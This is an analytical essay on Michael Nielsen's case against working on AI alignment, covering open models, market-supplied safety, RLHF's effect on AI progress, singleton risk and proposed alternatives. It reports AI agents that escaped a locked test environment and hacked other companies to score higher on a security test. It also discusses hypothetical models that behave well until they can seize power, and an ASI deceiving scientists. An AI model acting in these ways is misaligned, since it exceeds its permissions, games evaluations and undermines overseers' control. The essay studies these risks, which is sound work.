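Surprisingly, given all this, Nielsen had dropped his earlier opposition to open models by the 2025 postscript and was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of them. He wants outsiders to be able to test powerful models because he thinks closed ones are poorly tested. Their testers either work for the company or have limited access and want to stay on good terms with it. He also thinks, with low confidence, that open source is one way to stop power from concentrating in a few companies, though he notes that it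 still favours people with technical skills.

In the same essay, however, he cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, which concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. One could reconcile these positions by supporting open models now, while they are weak enough to study safely, and opposing them later. But Nielsen doesn't say when releases should stop. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so people would have little time to notice that a closed model was too dangerous to release before someone released an equally capable open one.

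### Safety depends on a system's surroundings

Nielsen says safety "is a property of a system in a particular environment", and he thinks many alignment researchers make a basic mistake by treating it as a property of the AI system alone. An ASI that is harmless in a world with strong defences against engineered viruses might be disastrous in a world without them. He adds that, depending on which recipes for ruin exist, ASI may be safe in few environments or none.

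Nielsen illustrates this with matches. People make fire safe mainly with building materials, alarms and fire brigades. In *Which Future?* he calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and says that such work has historically been much slower and more expensive than improving the product, and that the market has rewarded it less.

Safety matches light only on a specially treated strip, which prevents many accidents but doesn't stop an arsonist. Similarly, alignment could prevent a great deal of accidental harm from ASI without stopping anyone who wants to do harm and can get a different system. The analogy has an important limit, because a sufficiently powerful ASI might be able to stop other people's ASIs, while a match can't put out other people's fires.

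### An illustration with fifty builders

A simple calculation shows why one good system may not be enough. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from Nielsen. Suppose that 50 companies, governments and other groups can each build an ASI, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of building an unrestricted one, whatever the others do. The chance that any one of them avoids it is 0.98, so the chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least one unrestricted ASI is therefore

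1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or about 64 per cent.

Although each builder is very likely to behave well, at least one will probably build an unrestricted ASI. To reduce that overall chance to 5 per cent, each builder's chance of building one would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

With five builders instead of 50, the chance is about 10 per cent, so a treaty or a shortage of computing power that kept the number small would make a big difference.

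It also depends on the builders' chances being independent. If they all used the same safety method, and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, the overall chance would be 2 per cent. Real builders would influence one another. They might share good methods, but one that dropped its safeguards to get ahead might tempt others to do the same. An army that wants an unrestricted system will build one on purpose, so 2 per cent is far too low an estimate for it.

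Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody can intervene. If defenders could stop nine out of ten unrestricted systems before they did serious harm, the chance that at least one got through would be about 10 per cent. If the first ASI were safe and could stop all the others from being built, the chance would be zero.

### If the first ASI stops the rest

Steve Byrnes's objection concerns the possibility that the first ASI becomes a singleton, a single agent or organisation powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising. The other 49 builders would then never get their chance, and nearly everything would depend on the first ASI's goals. Nielsen quotes Byrnes as saying that in this case "alignment is the goal".

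In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd imagines that many people own obedient AIs that can improve themselves. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others. They play only once, because whoever attacks first probably wins, so they can't build trust. Herd expects this to end in disaster, possibly extinction or permanent dystopia. The first group to control such an AI would see that coming and would probably try to stop its rivals before they caught up, even at great risk. If so, the instability Nielsen describes is itself a reason for someone to seek sole control.

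The figures on open models don't show which outcome is more likely. A lead of three to seven months matters little if Davidson is right about how long an attacker would need to build infrastructure, but it matters a great deal if Kokotajlo is right about defenders who are six months behind.

Chris Leong, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's link to Nielsen's essay, argued that the alternatives to alignment "only buy time". Leong thinks defensive technology and better institutions will always be imperfect, whereas an aligned ASI could be reliable enough to keep the world safe permanently. That may be true, but Leong's plan depends on someone aligning an ASI, and if nobody yet knows how to do that, the extra time would be useful.

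The LessWrong commenter who argued that people have often seen dangers coming proposed a more modest role for alignment. Developers could give an ASI the principle that it must not develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The commenter reasoned that an ASI should be able to foresee such dangers too. But the rule restrains only the systems that have it, so in the example above, one ASI that declines to invent a weapon doesn't stop 49 others that might. Either every builder has to adopt the rule or one ASI has to enforce it, and an ASI that could enforce it on everyone would be a singleton.

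In reply to Byrnes, Nielsen says that alignment is a goal, but a subsidiary one that companies will pursue anyway. He adds that the focus on alignment has probably sped up the arrival of a singleton while also making one less likely. He doesn't explain how both could be true. Perhaps well-behaved products attract money to the whole industry, so ASI comes sooner but several companies reach it at about the same time.

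This doesn't really answer the objection. If there is going to be a singleton, whether it is aligned matters more than almost anything else, and calling alignment subsidiary doesn't change that. Another LessWrong commenter made the related point that whether people can control ASI affects what they should do about the danger, even though it may not decide whether ASI is dangerous. If control is possible, companies and countries should coordinate how they develop ASI. If it isn't, they may have to pause, try to make the ASI benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside it.

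### What a protective ASI would do to people

Even an aligned singleton might be a bad outcome. Matrice Jacobine, who had posted the link to Nielsen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to Leong on LessWrong that an ASI able to guarantee safety would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would obviously resist. Because governments know how much AI matters and can restrict the computing power it needs, Jacobine expects that solving the technical problem would produce an ASI that serves one state or one corporation, and regards either as a catastrophe for humanity's long-term future. Jacobine would rather develop AI in a decentralised way, use it to create abundance and reform institutions, and only then perhaps build an aligned ASI.

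One reply in the LessWrong thread on Nielsen's essay suggested that the developers could tell the ASI to preserve existing institutions. It might only give advice, or it might intervene only to prevent existential or nearly existential disasters. Jacobine answered that an ASI that advised only leaders would in effect be serving the state. That is a fair objection to an adviser, but it doesn't address an ASI that intervenes only against the worst dangers. Such an ASI would still take some power away from governments, since it would have to monitor their laboratories and stop some of the work there, but it could leave most of that work alone.

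In an essay on Interfluidity, Waldman considers what this protection would be like for everyone else. Waldman first doubts that an ASI can be aligned with "human values", because people's values conflict, and serving one faction might mean destroying another. Waldman then supposes that everyone could agree on a social welfare function, a precise rule for scoring how good an outcome is. An ASI that maximised the score would sometimes discover things that people could use to cause mass death. Because mass death would lower the score so much, the ASI might keep such a discovery secret, and might even deceive scientists to stop them from making it themselves.

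Waldman compares such an ASI to a virtuous state that keeps a monopoly on dangerous capabilities. It would face a dilemma because people value running their own lives. If it shared its knowledge, some people would use that knowledge to hurt others, but if it openly refused, people would resent it. An ASI with a crude idea of welfare might keep people alive and ignore their unhappiness. One with a richer idea might trick them into thinking they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. Human progress would end, and people would be the ASI's wards.

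Waldman's argument is strongest if Nielsen is right about dual use. If helpful and dangerous knowledge are closely connected, an ASI that wanted to withhold the dangerous part would have to withhold a lot of the helpful part too. But the deception comes from maximising a single score that gives too little weight to honesty and freedom, not from alignment itself. Developers could instead forbid the ASI to deceive people and have it refuse openly, much as governments keep weapon designs secret without pretending the weapons don't exist. People would still have to accept that something much cleverer than them was deciding what they could safely know, and many would consider that a great sacrifice, even for survival.

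## Whether alignment work adds to the danger, and the proposed alternatives

Nielsen gives two reasons for people who fear extinction to stay out of alignment work, and he doesn't always distinguish between them. The first is that alignment makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. The second is that companies will pay for alignment regardless of who else works on it, so one more person can do more good elsewhere. These claims need different evidence. Alignment might speed AI up and still reduce risk enough to be worth doing. And if companies already have all the alignment researchers they need, an extra researcher may be wasting effort without doing any harm.

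The two reasons also conflict. If a company would quickly replace any researcher who left, that researcher adds little to either safety or speed. Nielsen's harshest charge is that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. This charge can be true only if others would not soon have done the same work. Nielsen says he has "never so desperately hoped" to be "an ignorant boor and totally wrong".

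### Market-supplied and non-market safety

Market-supplied safety is safety that companies pay for because it serves their short- to medium-term interests. They supply it well when a failure hurts customers immediately and everyone can see whose fault it was. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles. His best example is aviation, where deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

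Markets do worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Non-market safety is safety that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. The history of the refrigerator, which Nielsen tells in his 2024 essay, includes both market and non-market safety. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. The switch protected customers but damaged the ozone layer, and fixing that took decades of science and an international treaty. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported the move away from CFCs partly because it had been looking for substitutes for over ten years and expected to sell them.

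Nielsen expects the dangers of ASI to be more like those of CFCs than those of ammonia, staying hidden in the models for a long time, with no single company clearly to blame. He believes the market supplies nearly all of today's technical alignment work. Extending his comparison with a weak-armed swimmer, he says that a swimmer paid enormous sums to do biceps curls would develop big biceps but swim very badly.

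But by Nielsen's own criteria, some alignment work is non-market safety. A company loses money the same day if its chatbot insults customers. If its model behaved well until it had a chance to seize power, the company would lose nothing until it was too late, and then everyone would suffer. Companies have some reason to prevent this, since their staff would be in danger too, but customers can't reward them for doing so because customers can't tell whether they have.

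### What RLHF did for ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the obvious case for testing whether alignment speeds up AI development. In 2023 Nielsen wrote that AI would have stayed on the inside pages of newspapers if ChatGPT had behaved as badly as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

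In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing RLHF. He argued that researchers can't easily study the harder problems of alignment until they have a basic solution to test. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use much of the same machinery. As for the added danger, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, that other methods worked nearly as well, and that people would eventually have adopted it anyway.

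He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up in a rush, leaving less time to study systems close to the dangerous level. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen during that period. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that people will come to hate taxes more. In a footnote he added much later, partly in response to Nielsen, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

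Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano answered that if total investment in AI was $200–500 billion, as Habryka estimated, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI spending, which would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

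They also disagreed about whether RLHF deserved the credit. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Another commenter said ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use. Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which an outside observer guessed had not had RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". If the guess was right, this supports Nielsen's argument, though Sydney is only one product and may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

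In a more recent incident, misbehaviour by AI agents slowed a company down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models. Better alignment might have prevented both the break-in and the pause.

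Alignment work probably does speed AI up, but the only estimates of how much RLHF did so are guesses of days or weeks. Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing" but offers no figure of his own. His best reply might be that weeks are the wrong measure, because ChatGPT also drew people and rival companies into the race. Christiano allowed that the new people might matter more than the lost time.

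### Safety that lets AI climb higher

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her get higher but won't stop her falling, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

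1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any that directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

On this argument, people shouldn't make AI safer. An obvious objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices and becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. They add that even if AI helped defence as much as attack, attack would sometimes get ahead, and one lapse could be catastrophic. They present the argument as a puzzle because its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is very implausible.

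The weak point in the case for withholding safety work is its assumption about how developers would respond to an early failure. A small, early failure is better than a large, late one only if it makes them stop or take more care. If they patch the fault and carry on, withholding safety work just adds an early disaster to the later one. Nielsen's argument doesn't depend on failure being certain, since he thinks an ASI that never disobeyed anyone would still be dangerous. But he shares the premise that safety work lets AI advance further than it otherwise would.

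### A break-even calculation

An alignment project that speeds up AI does net harm if the speed-up adds more to the risk from other destructive uses of ASI than the project removes from the risk of loss of control. Nobody has measured the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that loss of control carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and all other destructive uses carry 2 per cent. If a project cuts the risk of loss of control by a fiftieth, or 0.2 percentage points, it does net harm only if the speed-up raises the risk from other uses by more than a tenth. If both risks are 10 per cent, raising the risk from other uses by more than a fiftieth is enough.

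In general, let L be the risk from loss of control and D the risk from other destructive uses. If a project cuts L by a fraction *a* and raises D by a fraction *b*, it does net harm when

*b* × D > *a* × L, or *b* > *a* × L / D.

The more someone fears dangerous technology compared with rogue machines, the less acceleration they can accept. Nielsen and an alignment researcher could therefore agree about what a project does and still disagree about whether to do it. (The formula simply adds the two risks, which is reasonable while they are small. Haste may also raise L by leaving less time to solve alignment, and that would have to come off *a*.)

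Christiano's guesses can give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose that losing a given share of the time left to prepare for ASI raises D by the same share. If people have ten years, losing four weeks raises D by about 0.8 per cent, which is below both thresholds (2 and 10 per cent). If they have two years, it raises D by about 4 per cent, which is between the two. But the risk may not depend on preparation time in this way, and nobody knows how much RLHF has reduced the risk of losing control, if at all.

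### Whether companies supply enough alignment

Nielsen's advice to work on something other than alignment is easier to defend than his charge that alignment work does harm, because the advice requires only that other work be more useful. He says the world is always "well-supplied with people willing to do what capital wants", but that doesn't guarantee enough of the alignment work that matters most for survival.

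Companies do pay for some of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged it to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

But the break-in by OpenAI's agents the following summer suggests that the market leaves gaps in alignment too. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents inside their testing environment, and they still got out. We can't tell from one incident whether the company had too few people working on the problem or nobody yet knew how to solve it.

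Another recruit at an AI company would not necessarily fill the gaps, since the company may direct new staff to whatever helps its products. Outside reviewers such as METR can work on alignment while building the capacity that Nielsen wants outside the companies. His advice is most convincing for work that makes chatbots more pleasant to use and least so for work on detecting whether a model is hiding something.

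According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment. This gives some support to Nielsen's complaint that alignment gets attention at the expense of other dangers, though it is only one report.

A commenter on LessWrong rejected the advice altogether, calling alignment research the only organised effort to make the outcome good for humans. The commenter argued that companies and countries are already racing without restraint, so staying out of alignment would mean gambling on a friendly ASI. The commenter added that AI might soon do years of alignment research in months. Alignment research is not the only such effort, since other people are organising to slow the race down. But if the race would go on at much the same speed without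 alignment research, the argument for staying out of the field is weak.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Nielsen predicted in 2024 that companies would support safety as long as it helped them grow and tend to suppress it when it didn't. Employees tested this prediction in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff including senior executives had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary.

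Many insiders will ask for something that could cost their employers money, but this request has cost the companies nothing so far, and OpenAI endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the company as saying that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might accept a slowdown that bound everyone, but would lose ground by slowing down alone.

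After the break-in, Altman, whom Axios counts among the leading advocates of faster AI, told a podcast that AI development may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". This is close to Nielsen's view that defences need time to catch up.

Christiano thought the world would have gained one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Even a three-month slowdown that bound every company would gain at least three times as much time. That supports Nielsen's advice to work on slowing AI down, but it also makes the speed-up from alignment work look less important.

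Insiders may be useful because a warning from people who build the systems is harder to dismiss. Nielsen looks to the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a model. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. He knew that leaving wouldn't affect the bomb, and it didn't, but he later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties.

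### What Nielsen would do instead

Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks the second kind of work, which includes campaigning for a pause or slowdown, is nearly always the better way to contribute. The test is hard to apply because defensive work will depend more and more on AI, and will therefore bring the companies money and influence. Nielsen says he struggles with this every day and asks readers for ideas.

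In the talk, Nielsen recommends three overlapping programmes. Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Buterin's "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. "Coceleration" is Nielsen's word for speeding up safety along with capabilities, including the safety that markets won't supply.

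Nielsen has doubts about the first of these. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom's original paper even listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. A label that can justify building ASI gives little guidance on preventing ASI's dangers. Nielsen's partial answer is that independent judges should keep reassessing which technologies count as defensive.

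His ideas for external alignment are more concrete. Nielsen mentions a proposal by Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biotechnology company, for wearable devices that would detect germs and adjust the wearer's immune response. He also credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of what property costs in San Francisco. Nielsen thinks societies could afford to protect all their buildings if biological disasters became common enough, but most of the world could not pay anything close to San Francisco prices.

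Another possibility is a tax on dangerous AI, which would make companies pay for the harm their systems do to others. Nielsen says the right tax on an ASI that could wipe out humanity would be practically unlimited. Setting the rate would be difficult. US government estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions were about $50 under Obama, under $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden, and carbon is much easier to measure than a danger nobody has discovered. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

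Nielsen gives surveillance a large role, because people usually have to see a threat before they can stop it. He recognizes that it also gives those who conduct it power over the people they observe. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would prevent catastrophes while protecting the people under observation, and would rely on cryptography and divided powers more than on trust in the authorities. His main example is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Members of a consortium that does about 80 per cent of this work check orders against a database of known pathogens. Researchers have proposed checking encrypted orders, without revealing to the screening service what a customer is making. The companies could also keep sealed records, which an independent authority would open only if, for example, a new pandemic pathogen appeared.

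Even good surveillance has dangers. A list of the worst pathogens is useful to attackers, and so is the knowledge of people who defend against those pathogens. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Watchers may also fail to understand what they see. A nineteenth-century general shown the Manhattan Project could have guessed that it was important, but not what the uranium was for. In 2026 Nielsen still thought that surveillance with all the protections he wants was impossible "with current understanding".

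Nielsen now describes the real alignment problem as how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. A civilisation has to solve this problem repeatedly because each powerful new technology brings new threats, so he doesn't expect one technical breakthrough to make the world safe. Even machines that replaced humanity would face the same problem with their own successors. But people can keep solving it only if they survive each round with some control over what happens next, so preventing a rogue ASI remains as urgent as before.

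A LessWrong reader who had once known Nielsen struggled to work out what he was advocating, and noticed that the talk lists its three programmes without defining them. That is a fair complaint about the talk, though he says much more in his other essays. Nielsen's answer to what people should do instead is "I wish I knew", and in 2026 he said that nobody was anywhere near a convincing programme. He argues that people should develop ideas now even if they look unrealistic, because a disaster in the next decade or two could suddenly make governments willing to try them. That is a good reason to fund many different projects, but it doesn't help someone thinking of leaving alignment choose which one to join.
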